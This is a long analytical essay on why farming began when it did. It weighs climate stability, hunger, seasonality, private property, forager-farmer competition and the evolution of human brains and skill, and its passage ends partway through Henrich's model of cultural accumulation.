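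Nakagawa and colleagues compare this with revised dates from the Levant. Late Natufian settlement, with what may be the first attempts at cultivation, falls in the first stable period, and villages that lived mainly by farming appear in the second. Settled life declined in the unstable period between them. Richerson and colleagues point out that carbon dioxide kept rising throughout the Younger Dryas, so low carbon dioxide cannot explain that decline.

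But Suigetsu is about 8,300 km from the Levant. Nakagawa and colleagues reply that archaeologists routinely use the Greenland ice, which is 6,000 km away and at a very different latitude. That is a fair answer to anyone who relies on Greenland, but it does not show that the Levant's climate was also calm during Japan's two calm periods. A record with yearly layers from the Levant would settle the question, and Nakagawa and colleagues propose that test. Until someone produces one, the case rests on a match between two calm periods in Japan and two phases of settlement.

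They also argue against warmth as the cause, because parts of the tropics stayed warm enough for crops throughout the ice age, yet nobody farmed there. That seems right, but the same argument counts against stability, since tropical temperatures were also fairly steady in the figures from Rehfeld and colleagues. The obstacle there was either rainfall, carbon dioxide, which was low everywhere, or something other than climate. Richerson and colleagues conceded in 2001 that they could not tell whether drought, low carbon dioxide or one of the two kinds of climate swing had mattered most, and nobody has settled the question since.

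Joe Roe and Amaia Arranz-Otaegui combined the present ranges of 65 wild plants with simulations of past climates to map where each could have grown in West Asia. According to the University of Copenhagen's *New study maps where wheat, barley and rye grew* (2026), many ancestors of crops coped well with cold, dry conditions and did not necessarily spread when the climate improved. This counts against the idea that a warmer, wetter climate brought wild cereals to people who had lacked them. It is weaker evidence about the coldest part of the ice age, because the maps begin 14,700 years ago and a plant can survive in a place without yielding enough to live on.

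### Why farming would become compulsory

The second half of the argument is that competition for land favours groups that get more food from each square kilometre, because they can support more people on it. Their neighbours may copy them, sell their land, or lose it to a larger group. Even without fighting, farmers deplete the game and wild plants that nearby foragers depend on. Richerson and colleagues call this a competitive ratchet, because each step is hard to reverse. Farming can spread this way even if foragers don't find it attractive, since those who refuse end up outnumbered. It took about 4,000 years to spread from Southwest Asia to the Atlantic coast of Europe, although its advance stalled for long periods in places such as Denmark.

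Richerson and colleagues use simple mathematics to show that population pressure would have built up much faster than Mark Cohen proposed in 1977. Cohen argued that it grew slowly over the ice age until people had to grow food, which would explain why farming began so late. But a population growing by 1% a year multiplies about 21,000 times in 1,000 years, which would turn a band of 100 into 2.1 million.

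No population grows like that for long, because food runs short. The standard equation for growth with a ceiling is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the number of people, K is the number the land can support, and r is the growth rate when food is plentiful. The ratio f = N/K measures crowding. The time it takes to go from crowding f₀ to crowding f is

t = (1/r) × ln[f(1 − f₀) / (f₀(1 − f))]

A population with an intrinsic growth rate of 1% a year grows from 1% to 99% of its carrying capacity in about 920 years. If an invention then doubles that capacity, the population reaches 99% of the new level in about another 460 years. An archaeologist objected that people had all of Asia to fill first. Richerson and colleagues answer that 10,000 people could have filled the Old World, at one forager per square kilometre, in about 1,400 years. These times are all far shorter than the roughly 30,000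 years over which Cohen's account needs population pressure to build.

The next version of the model adds innovation, so income per head falls as the population grows and rises as technology improves. Population grows at the rate 0.02 × (y − 0.1), where y is income as a share of its maximum and 0.1 is bare subsistence. Technology improves at the rate 0.005 × (0.2 − y), because people start to innovate once income drops below 0.2. The two rates are equal when y is 0.12, and from then on both population and technology grow by 0.04% a year. Doubling the innovation coefficient (0.005) raises that growth to 0.067%, while doubling the population coefficient (0.02) raises it only to 0.044%. Over the long run, people in the model are nearly always short of food, and the pace of growth depends mostly on how fast they find better ways to get it.

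The mathematics rules out a slow build-up of hunger over tens of thousands of years, but it doesn't show that hunger was constant. Richerson and colleagues accept that in the changeable climate of the ice age, populations probably spent a lot of time well above or well below what the land could support. The model also can't explain the pace of innovation, because that pace is one of its inputs.

### What the bunching of dates can prove

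The one-in-seven-billion chance that seven random origins would all fall in the Holocene applies only if someone chose the Holocene before looking at the dates, and nobody did. A fairer test is the chance that four random dates would fall as close together as the four Old World origins, which span the 5,500 years between the first farmers of Southwest Asia and those of Sudan. That chance is about one in 41,000, or about one in 73 if the count starts only 35,000 years ago.

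It is also a mistake to treat the dates as independent. On a connected land mass, a region that was slow to start farming would have got its crops from a neighbour and could no longer have invented farming itself, so independent origins have to fall close together. Close dates alone are therefore weak evidence that a change in climate made farming possible.

The fact that farming began independently in several regions needs explaining. Suppose each of the four Old World regions had a constant chance of starting to farm, averaging once in 300,000 years, and that farming took 5,000 years to spread from the first region to the rest. The chance that even one of the other three would start on its own before farming reached it is about 5%, so we should expect farming to start in one region and spread slowly to the others. For a 50% chance that all three would start on their own, the rate would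 have to be about a hundred times higher.

Farming was therefore not equally likely to begin at any time. Something greatly raised the odds in several places at about the same time. A slow build-up of people or skills could do that in one region, but it would be odd for separate continents to reach that point together. People had lived in the Americas for only a small fraction of the time they had lived in Africa, yet they were growing squash by 10,000 years ago. A change in the climate or the air would have reached both hemispheres within a few thousand years. This seems to me the best argument for an external cause, although it doesn't show whether the cause was steadier weather or air richer in carbon dioxide, and a better climate sets only the earliest date at which farming could begin.

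### The last warm period

The world was also warm about 125,000 years ago, in the last interglacial, and nobody farmed then. Richerson and colleagues reply that people then were not yet modern in behaviour, and that the warm period may have been less stable than the Holocene. Antarctic ice shows each of the last four interglacials as a short, sharp peak of warmth, whereas the Holocene has been a long plateau.

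They admit that the second reply is weak. The Greenland core that suggests an unstable interglacial conflicts with another core from nearby, and some other records indicate a stable climate from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago. Carbon dioxide stayed high for about 20,000 years. They estimate that 10,000 years of suitable climate should be enough for people to make visible progress towards farming. If the climate was stable for that long, it was suitable for farming and some other condition was missing.

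That leaves the first reply, but if people 125,000 years ago could not have developed farming in a good climate, then the capacity was not latent for most of our species' history, and the climate accounts for only the last part of the delay.

### Ohalo II

The ice-age camp at Ohalo II poses the opposite problem. People there may have been growing edible grasses 23,000 years ago, near the coldest point of the ice age, when carbon dioxide levels were low and the climate supposedly ruled farming out. In 2001, Richerson and colleagues knew the site only for its heavy use of wild plants. They expected ice-age people to harvest wild barley when it was abundant, but thought no stand would have stayed productive long enough for people to build a way of life around it.

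Small-scale cultivation fits the climate explanation fairly well. Some 11,500 years passed between the cultivation at Ohalo II and the first farmers, whereas in a good climate people made the same transition in about 4,000. This suggests that people knew how to plant but something kept the practice from growing. Calling ice-age farming impossible is still too strong, because at most the climate made it impossible to sustain and build on.

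Rehfeld and colleagues note that the period from 27,000 to 19,000 years ago contains only one small example of the abrupt warmings in the Greenland record. If those warmings were the main obstacle to farming, people had 8,000 years largely free of them, twice as long as the fastest path to farming took. Defenders of the climate explanation therefore have to rely on the smaller climate swings, drought and low carbon dioxide, all of which were present at the time.

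### California and Australia

Much of western North America and Australia had no farming until Europeans arrived, although the Holocene climate was as stable there as elsewhere and parts of California resemble Southwest Asia. This casts doubt on the claim that farming was compulsory, but not on the claim that a good climate was necessary.

Richerson and colleagues answer that people in both places were also moving toward farming, only slowly. Californians began to rely on stones for grinding small seeds after about 4,500 years ago, made acorns a staple after 2,800 years ago, and added large quantities of small seeds again after 1,200 years ago. Australians took up intensive plant gathering about 3,500 years ago. In Japan, the Jomon people lived in villages and made huge amounts of pottery 11,000 years ago, but the first clear signs of domestic plants appear about 8,000 years later. Farmers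 rarely went back to foraging, though some did in southern Sweden and the Great Basin of North America.

These slow cases support the first half of the argument, because even the slowest regions left clear traces of change within 10,000 years, while ice-age people had three times as long and left very few. But the slow cases also make the second half hard to test. "In the long run" has no end date, so a region that never farmed can always be counted as one that had not started yet.

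California had fewer obstacles to farming than most places that went without it. The climate was suitable, and farmers in the deserts to the east were growing maize with irrigation. Richerson and colleagues think the same methods would have worked in California with modest changes, but maize never spread there, and Californians went on gathering acorns.

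## Need, plenty and social rules: rival accounts of why farming began

The case of the Californians who continued to rely on acorns suggests that people can be able to farm but have no good reason to. Several accounts of how farming began therefore focus on what gave people a reason. Supporters of these accounts doubt that ignorance ever kept anyone from farming. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, cite the archaeologist Kent Flannery, who knew of no human group unaware that plants grow from seeds.

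Early farming also produced less food per hour of work than foraging. Bowles compared 15 crops, grown by methods like those of the first farmers, with the wild foods of five foraging peoples. The crops gave only 63% as many calories per hour, and the real gap was probably larger, because recent foragers mostly live on land that nobody else wanted. But farming needed far less land. One hectare of early Neolithic wheat could provide more than two-thirds of the calories a family of five needs in a year, while comparable foragers used about 60 km² for every five people, roughly 4,000 times as much as the farmers would need.

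### Hunger and crowding

The Danish economist Ester Boserup argued in 1965 that population growth forces people to use land more intensively. Farmers with plenty of forest can crop a clearing for a year or two and then leave it for twenty years to recover. When there are more of them, they have to come back sooner, and then they must weed, manure and plough. Each hectare yields more food, but each hour of work yields less, so on her account farmers do this only when they run short of land. Boserup was writing about people who already farmed, but Mark Cohen applied similar reasoning to foragers in 1977.

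Ancient cemeteries can help test whether population growth pushed people into farming. A growing population has many children, so more of its dead are young. Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel and colleagues used this to estimate growth before and after farming began. Bowles and Choi report that the first farming in the Levant followed almost 800 years in which the population was stable or shrinking, and that in North America the decline before farming lasted even longer. Populations grew slowly afterwards, probably because settled women had children at shorter intervals. Some of the earliest farming also took place in areas where wild food was abundant, such as Abu Hureyra in Syria, which lay near a gazelle migration route.

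A falling population is evidence against crowding as the cause of farming, but not against every kind of shortage. The economist Vernon Smith suggested in 1975 that hunters had killed so much game that an hour of hunting brought in less and less, until growing food became a better use of their time. A low average return from crops doesn't contradict this, because a small plot on the best land near home may well have returned more per hour than the least rewarding wild foods, even if living entirely on crops did not.

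A sudden cold spell might also have made wild food scarce. Dow, Reed and Olewiler proposed that the population grew in the warmth after the ice age, and that a cold spell called the Younger Dryas then drove people into a few favourable places, where labour was so plentiful that some people turned to growing food. The dates fit this account badly, because the first domestic crops in Southwest Asia appear about 11,500 years ago, just after the cold ended. People may have cultivated wild plants for some centuries before that, possibly during the cold, but a reassessment in 2010 cast doubt on the main evidence for this, from Abu Hureyra. In other regions farming began well over a thousand years after the cold spell, so the cold can explain one origin at most. The proposed mechanism could still work without the cold, since people also come together at rich sites in good times.

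### Diets beside Lake Titicaca

In *Altiplano agricultural origins was a process of economic resilience, not hardship*, Flores-Blanco, Hall and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of a meat shortage in the bones of people who lived near Lake Titicaca, 3,800 metres up in the Andes. Nitrogen in bone contains more of its heavy isotope when a person eats more meat. If scarce game had pushed people towards crops, the heavy isotope should have become rarer over time. It averaged 9.4 parts per thousand above the standard in 20 people who lived 9,000 to 6,500 years ago, and 9.0 in 16 people who lived 5,300 to 3,000 years ago, when farming and herding took hold. Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

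The team's best estimate is that plants made up about 84% of the diet in both periods. The figure depends on how isotopes change between food and bone, and assumptions that fit the data nearly as well give 90% or 95%. The animal bones also show little change. Large mammals continued to dominate, apart from one hearth full of bird bones, whereas hungry hunters would be expected to turn to rodents, birds and fish. Among the large mammals, llamas and their relatives became more common and deer less common, which suggests that people were beginning to manage herds.

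This is good evidence that people at Titicaca did not go hungry during the transition to farming in those millennia. It is less conclusive about how they came to depend on plants, because they already did so 9,000 years ago, and the cause predates the earliest skeleton in the series. Isotope analysis also cannot distinguish wild potatoes from planted ones, so people could have taken up farming without leaving a trace in their bones.

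### Better times

Perhaps farming began because foragers had plenty of food. People with a surplus can risk experimenting, and seeds and methods spread further where more people live close together. Kavanagh and colleagues compared this idea with two others, that people farmed to survive worsening conditions and that each region had its own causes. In their statistical model of 220 foraging societies, environment, geography and culture accounted for 77% of the differences in population density. They then combined the model with reconstructions of past climates to estimate how many foragers each part of the world could have supported between 21,000 and 4,000 years ago. In all 12 centres of origin they examined, conditions were improving and potential density was rising when domestication began, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *On the origins of agriculture, researchers uncover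 new clues* (2018).

This is compatible with the cemetery evidence of a flat or falling population, because the two methods measure different things. Kavanagh and colleagues estimated how many people the land could support, while Bocquet-Appel estimated how fast the actual population was growing. If the land could support more people but the population did not grow, people were less crowded than before. Together, the two results are stronger evidence against the idea of population pressure than either is alone. They also weaken the idea that farming needed denser settlement, because denser settlement requires more people, not just room for them.

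Finding that the climate improved in 12 centres also does little by itself to explain why farming began there, because conditions improved after the ice age across much of the world, including places where nobody farmed. Richer land could even have delayed farming. Matranga points out that it raises crop yields but also makes foraging more rewarding, and either effect could be stronger.

### Harsher seasons and the granary

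Matranga's own explanation is based on how food was spread over the year and hardly at all on the total amount. About 22,000 years ago, the Earth's axis was less tilted than it later became, and the northern summer came when the planet was furthest from the Sun, so the northern seasons differed less. By 12,000 years ago, the contrast in sunlight between those seasons was greater than it had been for 50,000 years. Foragers in the regions most affected had plenty of food for part of the year and very little for the rest. They had to store food to get through the lean season, so they had to stay near their stores.

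His model has one band, two places and two months. A hill yields 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, where σ measures how seasonal the climate is. A valley yields nothing in July and 1 − σ + γ in December, so γ is what the band gains by moving down for the winter. A band that moves eats 1 + σ and then 1 − σ + γ, but cannot keep a store. A band that settles on the hill stores its summer surplus and eats 1 unit in each month. Matranga measures welfare by adding the logarithms of the two months' food, which gives a hungry month extra weight. Settling is then better when

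(1 + σ)(1 − σ + γ) < 1

Suppose γ is 0.2. If σ is 0.4, a moving band eats 1.4 units in July and 0.8 in December. The product is 1.12, above the 1 it would get by settling, so it keeps moving. If σ rises to 0.7, it eats 1.7 and 0.5, and the product drops to 0.85. It then does better to settle, even though its total food falls from 2.2 units to 2. The band switches at a σ of about 0.56. The hill's yield cannot be negative, so σ cannot exceed 1, and a band whose valley adds more than 0.5 never settles.

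In this account, farming comes after settlement and storage. People who live all year beside a granary and wild grain have already solved much of the problem of farming, and some will eventually start to plant.

The model also explains why people would accept a way of life that left them shorter. Settled people gave up some food in exchange for a steady supply. In a longer version of the model, the hungry season also limits the number of children in nomadic bands, so those who survive have more to eat on average. Settled people have more children and end up with less food each. Evidence from skeletons fits this fairly well. When a child starts growing again after a period of starvation, the new growth leaves a layer of spongy bone called a Harris line. Foragers in the Central Ohio Valley averaged 165 cm in height and 11 Harris lines. The farmers who followed them were about 3 cm shorter but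 had only four lines. Across seven places, the number of lines fell markedly in five, showed no clear change in one and rose slightly in one.

Height is the weaker part of this evidence, because disease also stunts children, and living crowded together with animals spreads disease. The Natufians became shorter when they settled, before cereals were their staple food. Matranga takes this as a sign that they were eating less, but more disease could also explain it. The drop in Harris lines is harder to explain by disease.

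For a statistical test, he divided the world's land into squares of 3.75 degrees and the past 22,000 years into periods of 500 years, and took temperature and rainfall from a climate simulation. In a comparison of places, an extra 8°C between winter and summer goes with farming about 1,500 years earlier. His introduction gives 1,000 years for the same effect, so the size is uncertain even on his own figures. Those dates include farming that people borrowed from neighbours. He therefore also estimated the odds that a place would invent farming in any one period:

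| Difference between winter and summer | Odds of inventing farming in 500 years |
|---|---|
| 0°C | 1 in 20,000 |
| 12°C (the average) | 1 in 2,600 |
| 20°C | 1 in 700 |
| 33°C (the highest) | 1 in 77 |

The link between seasonality and the invention of farming holds when Matranga controls for today's seasons and for the number of wild plants suitable for domestication. In a separate set of 750 sites in western Eurasia, seasonality predicts the arrival of farming better than year-to-year variation does, although the two are closely related. But the odds in the table are based on only seven inventions, and the link is no longer statistically significant when he leaves out the places that never took up farming. The data are much better evidence of where farming was likely than of why it began when it did.

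The order of events is a more direct test. For each of the seven origins, Matranga checked whether the seasons had become more pronounced, whether people had settled before farming, whether heavy storage came after settling, and whether storage came before farming. He found support in 22 of the 28 checks. But in Mexico and eastern North America, people grew some crops before they settled, which goes against the theory's central claim. He suggests that short settled phases may have left no trace, which is possible, but that explanation would excuse almost any failed prediction.

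The account fits the evidence from the tropics well, unlike the argument from a steadier climate. People in places that stayed warm through the ice age had no winter to store food for, but farming began in the parts of the tropics with a severe dry season. The account fits the previous warm period less well. The Earth's orbit was more elliptical 125,000 years ago than in the early Holocene, which made the northern seasons even more extreme, but there is no sign that anyone settled down and stored food then.

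### Who owns the harvest

Storing a harvest is worthwhile only if other people leave it alone, but many foraging groups require anyone who brings in a large amount of food to share it. Half a century ago, two men of the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, planted some rice. The rest of the group harvested it, everyone shared it out, and the two men gave up farming.

Bowles and Choi argue that such rules were the main obstacle. One person can start planting barley whatever the neighbours do, but nobody can introduce private property alone. In their model, people meet in pairs, and each brings something worth v. Sharers, whom they call Civics, divide food equally with each other and fight anyone known for refusing to share. Owners, whom they call Bourgeois, keep what they produce and defend it. They usually respect other people's possessions, but dispute them with probability μ. Losing a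 fight costs c, which is more than v. Owners do better than sharers only if their share of the group exceeds

b* = [v(1 − μ) + c(1 + μ)] / 2c

With v at 1, c at 2 and μ at 0.5, the threshold is 87.5%. Below it, owners lose so much in fights that they go back to sharing.

Farming changes the threshold because a field or a tame animal is easier to mark off and defend than a herd of gazelle, so μ is lower. It also has a cost. A farmer has to put aside seed, and loses that as well if someone takes the crop. Suppose farming yields 10% less than foraging after seed, the seed amounts to 0.3, and μ falls to 0.1. An individual then gains by farming once 29% of the group are owners, and ownership sustains itself among farmers at about 75%. These values are only an illustration, but they show how the same group could end up in very different positions:

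| Owners in the group | What follows |
|---|---|
| Under 29% | Everyone keeps foraging and sharing |
| 29% to 75% | Some people plant, but ownership breaks down and they give up |
| 75% to 87.5% | Farming makes possessions safer, and farming and ownership spread together |
| Over 87.5% | Ownership spreads even among foragers, and farming can follow |

Bowles and Choi count Ohalo II and the Batek among the cases where farming failed to take hold. They think people at Abu Hureyra and in the fishing villages of coastal Peru first came to own houses, stores and nets, and later extended the same ownership rules to crops.

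It is hard to explain how so many people could become owners at once. In the model it happens by chance, and a steadier climate improves the odds by letting foragers settle, which makes their belongings easier to recognise as theirs. If settling lowers μ from 0.5 to 0.1, the number of owners needed in a band of ten falls from nine to eight. If each person has a 10% chance of trying ownership in a given year, the chance that at least nine do so in the same year is about one in 110 million, and the chance that at least eight do is about one in 2.7 million. Across thousands of bands and thousands of years, this will happen occasionally. It would almost never happen in a village of a hundred families, and Bowles and Choi suggest that people in large villages may have discussed and agreed on new rules.

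They find support in figures for 870 recent small-scale societies. If mixed economies are unstable, they should be rare, and only 21% of these societies got between 35% and 65% of their food from farming. About 23% got no more than 15%, and another 23% got at least 85%. If societies were spread evenly over the whole range, about 30% would fall in the middle group and 15% at each end, so the clustering at the extremes is real but modest.

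California is again a difficult case, because people there owned boats, stores and bead money long before Europeans arrived but did not farm. Bowles and Choi answer that wild food was so good that farming would not have been worthwhile even if everyone had respected property. That may be true, but it means that private property alone was not enough to start farming. There is also little evidence about ownership rules from before writing, and the best of it is indirect. At Çatalhöyük in Anatolia, for example, people 9,000 years ago kept crops in hard-to-reach storerooms in their houses but displayed the remains of their hunts in shared spaces. Bowles and Choi have also changed their minds about whether farming or private property came first. In 2002 they thought farming did. In their 2013 paper, *Coevolution of farming and private property during the early Holocene*, they described the two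 as developing together, and by 2019 they thought it unlikely that farming came first.

### How a worse bargain could spread

Once a few groups farmed, the competitive ratchet that Richerson and colleagues describe could carry farming to the rest. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, adapted the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey, with farmers in the role of the predator:

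dH/dt = g_H H(1 − H/K_H) − d_H HF

dF/dt = g_F F(1 − F/K_F) + a d_H HF − d_F HF

H and F are the numbers of foragers and farmers, K is the number of each that the land can support, and g is their growth rate, which for farmers includes new arrivals. The HF terms represent the effects of contact. Foragers disappear at the rate d_H through violence, disease, loss of hunting grounds or migration, and d_F is the corresponding rate for farmers. The term with the parameter a adds foragers who take up farming. When farmers grow by 2% a year and foragers by 1.5%, both survive if d_H is below about 0.01 and d_F below about 0.02. If d_H is higher, only the farmers remain.

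The team fitted the model to radiocarbon dates from three regions that incoming farmers settled. In eastern Iberia the farmers outnumbered the foragers after about 175 years, and the foragers were gone after about 340. In Denmark the same changes came after about 460 and 735 years, and on the Japanese island of Kyushu after about 420 and 520. In more than half of the acceptable runs for Denmark, foragers were still present at the end of the period.

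Contact between the two groups can therefore explain the replacement without any change in climate, which the model holds constant. The individual rates are much less certain than the overall pattern because each region has only 58 to 102 dates, which fit a wide range of values. Competition may have been milder elsewhere. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, a genetic study of central Europe, fitted similar equations and estimated that the two groups competed for only about a fifth of their resources.

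The model begins with farmers already present, so it doesn't explain why anyone farmed first. But it does mean the other accounts have to explain only why a few groups started, not why most groups did.

### Wild barley in Uzbekistan

People cut wild grain, one of the steps that could lead to farming, over a wider area than archaeologists used to think. At Toda Cave in southern Uzbekistan, Zhou, Spengler and colleagues (2025), in *9,000-year-old barley consumption in the foothills of central Asia*, found stone blades, wild barley, pistachio shells and apple seeds from about 9,200 years ago. The blades have the gloss that comes from cutting stalks, and the cave also held grinding stones. The region was much wetter then than it is now. The date of the barley itself is slightly less firm, since direct measurements in *Archaeobotanical investigations at high-elevation sites of the Pamir Mountains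 and fergana foothills* place the oldest grain between about 9,250 and 8,780 years ago.

If these people were only gathering, they had grain, tools, skill and a good climate, and still did not farm. They were not the first to do this. Abdo, Palomo Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)*, studied sickle blades that Natufians used on wild cereals about 2,500 years before farming began in the region, so harvesting wild grain evidently did not necessarily lead to planting it.

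The Max Planck Society's *Discovery of a precursor to agriculture* (2025) presents the Uzbek find as a challenge to the idea that cultivation began as one group's response to population pressure or a changing climate. That goes too far, because people could have harvested grain over a wide area and still had a special reason to start planting it in one part of that area. The barley also may not have been entirely wild. Nearly half the grains lack the usual tight hull, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Scientists Uncover 9,000-Year-Old Barley Use in Central Asia* (2025), and hull-less barley is otherwise known mainly as a crop. Farming in Southwest Asia was more than 2,000 years old by then, and the excavators are considering whether it had already spread this far east.

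### Possibility, reward or institution

The accounts disagree about what foragers lacked before they farmed.

| Account | What was missing | What supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier climate, more carbon dioxide | Possibility | The end of the ice age |
| Crowding, loss of game, the Younger Dryas | Reward | A shortage of wild food |
| Harsher seasons | Reward | A hungry part of the year, which made storage and settlement pay |
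| Plenty | Possibility or reward | Better land, and perhaps more people on it |
| Private property | A complementary institution | New rules, which settled life made easier to adopt |

If farming was impossible until the environment changed, people who tried to live by it in the ice age would have failed however much they wanted to succeed. If it was possible but unrewarding, they would have succeeded but been worse off for it, and the change in the environment only put pressure on people to farm.

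A missing institution is harder to classify as part of the system or part of its environment. For one Batek man with a rice plot, his neighbours' habit of sharing was an outside condition that made farming impossible. But for the Batek as a group, the habit was part of how they lived, and they could have changed it in the same forest and the same climate. If the whole group is the system, new rules are a change in the system, and farming was not latent in the group as it stood. Bowles and Choi give the climate a large role, but a better climate only made farming more feasible and the new rules more likely; it could not create the rules.

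Explanations based on plenty can imply either that farming was possible earlier or that it was not. Kavanagh, in Colorado State University's *New Clues to the Origins of Agriculture*, maintains that conditions "needed to improve" before farming could develop, which implies that it had been impossible. But if better conditions merely gave people the time and company to experiment, farming had already been possible.

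The ice age offers some evidence that something besides a lack of reward held farming back. A human population can fill its land within a couple of thousand years, so ice-age foragers must have run short of food many times in many places. These shortages gave them the motive that Boserup and Cohen describe, yet no known group came to live by farming, which suggests that the climate was a real barrier. But that barrier was gone everywhere by the early Holocene, and farming still began 7,000 years later in eastern North America than in Southwest Asia. Climate cannot easily explain that delay, though differences in reward or in the rules of ownership could.

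## Whether the capacity was already there: brains, culture and population size

Climate, hunger and rules of ownership can explain why farming began so late only if earlier people already had minds capable of it. Archaeologists can't test the minds of people who died 50,000 years ago, so they look for traces of habits that seem to need a mind like ours. They call these habits behavioural modernity. Lists of these traces differ, but most include ornaments, engraved designs, bone tools and tools with several parts. Archaeologists reason that someone who wears a necklace to show which group they belong to can probably also plan, teach and keep to shared rules, as a farmer must. But people who left no necklaces may have been just as able to make them, so missing traces don't show that the ability was missing.

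### One late change or a slow build-up

The archaeologist Richard Klein thinks modern behaviour began with a genetic change in the brain about 50,000 years ago. Stone Pages (2009), an archaeology news site, quotes his argument that the new habits "significantly enhanced human fitness", meaning people's ability to survive and reproduce. If he is right, people had been able to farm for at most 38,500 years before anyone did, and the absence of farms in the last interglacial needs no further explanation.

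Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected the idea of a late revolution in 2000. They argued that the items on the list turn up in Africa one at a time, at scattered sites, over more than 200,000 years, and that the change looks sudden in Europe because people arrived there with the habits already formed. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, cites barbed bone points from Africa that are 89,000 years old. At Blombos Cave in South Africa, people were piercing shells for necklaces and cutting a grid pattern into ochre about 70,000 years ago.

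Klein could explain these finds by dating his genetic change earlier, but it is harder for him to explain why the habits came and went. Dienekes (2009), an anthropology blog, carries a summary of evidence that modern behaviour appeared in sub-Saharan Africa and then disappeared for a time. A gene that helps people survive and reproduce should spread rather than disappear, but people can easily lose knowledge.

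### The sapient paradox

The archaeologist Colin Renfrew called the long wait the sapient paradox. In *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, Renfrew (2013) asked why the great changes in how people live began only about 10,000 years ago if the genetic basis of humankind was in place 200,000 years ago.

Renfrew had argued for an early date in *Becoming Human* (2006). People left Africa about 60,000 years ago, and their descendants spread separately to Asia, Australia, Europe and eventually the Americas. All of these populations have fully developed language today, so the people who left must already have had the capacity for it. He concluded that a child born now differs very little in innate capacities from one born 60,000 years ago.

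The same argument works for farming, and New Guinea is a good test. People had reached that part of the world by about 45,000 years ago, and their descendants began to farm independently of Southwest Asia and China. It is simpler to suppose that the ancestors they shared with other farmers already had the mental abilities farming takes than that the same abilities evolved separately in several places. But the argument applies only as far back as those common ancestors, so it does not show that people 100,000 or 300,000 years ago had those abilities.

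Renfrew's own answer to the paradox was that people had lacked certain shared understandings, such as property and measurable value, which exist only because a community accepts them. He thought settled life and farming produced the idea of property, whereas Bowles and Choi came to prefer the view that property came before farming.

### The shape of the braincase

Brains do not fossilise, but a cast of the inside of the skull, called an endocast, records their size and outer shape. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018), Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz compared endocasts of 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils of different ages. By 300,000 years ago, brains were already as large as those of people today, but their shape changed much later. The Jebel Irhoud endocasts are long and low, like those of Neanderthals, and even endocasts about 100,000 years old are not yet fully round. Only those younger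 than 35,000 years have the same shape as those of living people.

In *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, Neubauer explains why the shape might matter. The rounder brain bulges in the parietal area, which combines information from elsewhere in the brain, and in the cerebellum, which contributes to movement, language and social thinking. Babies today are born with rather long brains that become round within a few months, while much of the brain's wiring is forming. Neubauer therefore suspects that early brain development changed within our species, although he accepts that the functions of these regions did not necessarily change with their shape.

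Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues (2022), in *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens*, conclude the opposite, that the brain has not evolved substantially in the past 200,000 years. They studied skulls about 160,000 years old from Herto in Ethiopia. The adults' endocasts differ in shape from ours, but those of fossil children look like those of children today. The difference appears only as the face and the base of the skull keep growing, which suggests that it is related to chewing or breathing rather than thinking.

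Neubauer had already considered a similar objection, that a large brain behind a small face ends up round. He replied that large brains and modern faces both appeared long before the rounding. This is a reasonable answer to the general idea, but it does not explain why the fossil children already look modern. The children are the better evidence about the brain itself, though there are very few of them.

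Even if the brain did change, it is doubtful that the ability to farm arose as late as the latest date for that change. People in New Guinea and Australia also have round braincases, and their ancestors had left mainland Asia by 45,000 years ago. Unless the rounding happened separately in several places, its genetic basis must have existed before then. A new shape also doesn't necessarily mean a better mind. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* tested six models of how skulls evolved and found that changes in the braincase fitted random drift and long periods of stability better than steady selection.

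Gunz, Tilot and colleagues (2019), in *Neandertal Introgression Sheds Light on Modern Human Endocranial Globularity*, found stretches of Neanderthal DNA in living people that are associated with a slightly less rounded braincase. These stretches affect genes involved in making nerve cells and insulating their fibres. This supports Neubauer's idea that brain shape and brain development are connected, but it doesn't show whether a longer brain would have prevented anyone from farming.

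### Selection since the ice age

Renfrew's claim that people have hardly changed in 60,000 years was easier to defend in 2006 than it is now. Geneticists have since recovered DNA from thousands of ancient skeletons, which lets them test whether a gene variant spread faster than chance would allow. *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation* (Akbari and colleagues, 2024) reports strong signs of selection at 347 places in the genome, using DNA from more than 8,000 people who lived in western Eurasia during the past 14,000 years. Many of the variants affect skin colour, body fat or resistance to disease.

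Combinations of variants that go with higher intelligence-test scores and longer schooling today also became more common, but the dates do not support the idea that minds had to improve before people could farm. The series starts only about 2,500 years before the first farmers, so most of the change came after farming began, and farming may well have caused some of it. Test scores and schooling are also measures from modern industrial societies, and nobody knows what the same variants did for a herder 6,000 years ago. And a change in western Eurasia could not have prepared people in Mexico or New Guinea to farm.

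Most of Australia had no farming before Europeans arrived, yet Aboriginal Australians have since learned to farm as other people do. The ability to farm therefore does not require thousands of years of selection in farming villages. Geneticists can say little about selection on the mind during the much longer period between 100,000 and 14,000 years ago, because they have few genomes from that time to compare.

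### Henrich's model of lost and accumulated skill

If brains were ready long before farming, people may have been short of knowledge instead. Henrich's model shows how a population can fail to build up knowledge, or lose it, even though everyone in it is as clever as people elsewhere. Imagine N people who are all learning one skill, such as making nets. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person. Copies usually fall short of the original by an amount α, but learners make different mistakes, and β measures how widely the results spread. Now and then a lucky error or an experiment leaves a learner better than the master. From one generation to the next, the average skill changes by

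−α + β(ε + ln N)

where ε is a constant of about 0.577 and ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula compares a gain with a loss. With the bell-like curve that Henrich assumes for skill, which has a long tail of exceptional people, the best of N people is on average β ln N above the group's mean. That is the gain from copying the best person rather than just anyone. The average learner then ends up α − βε below that person, because the typical loss is α and the lucky few pull the average up by βε. Skill accumulates if the gain exceeds the loss. It stays the same when the two are equal, which happens at a critical number of learners,

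N* = e^(α/β − ε)

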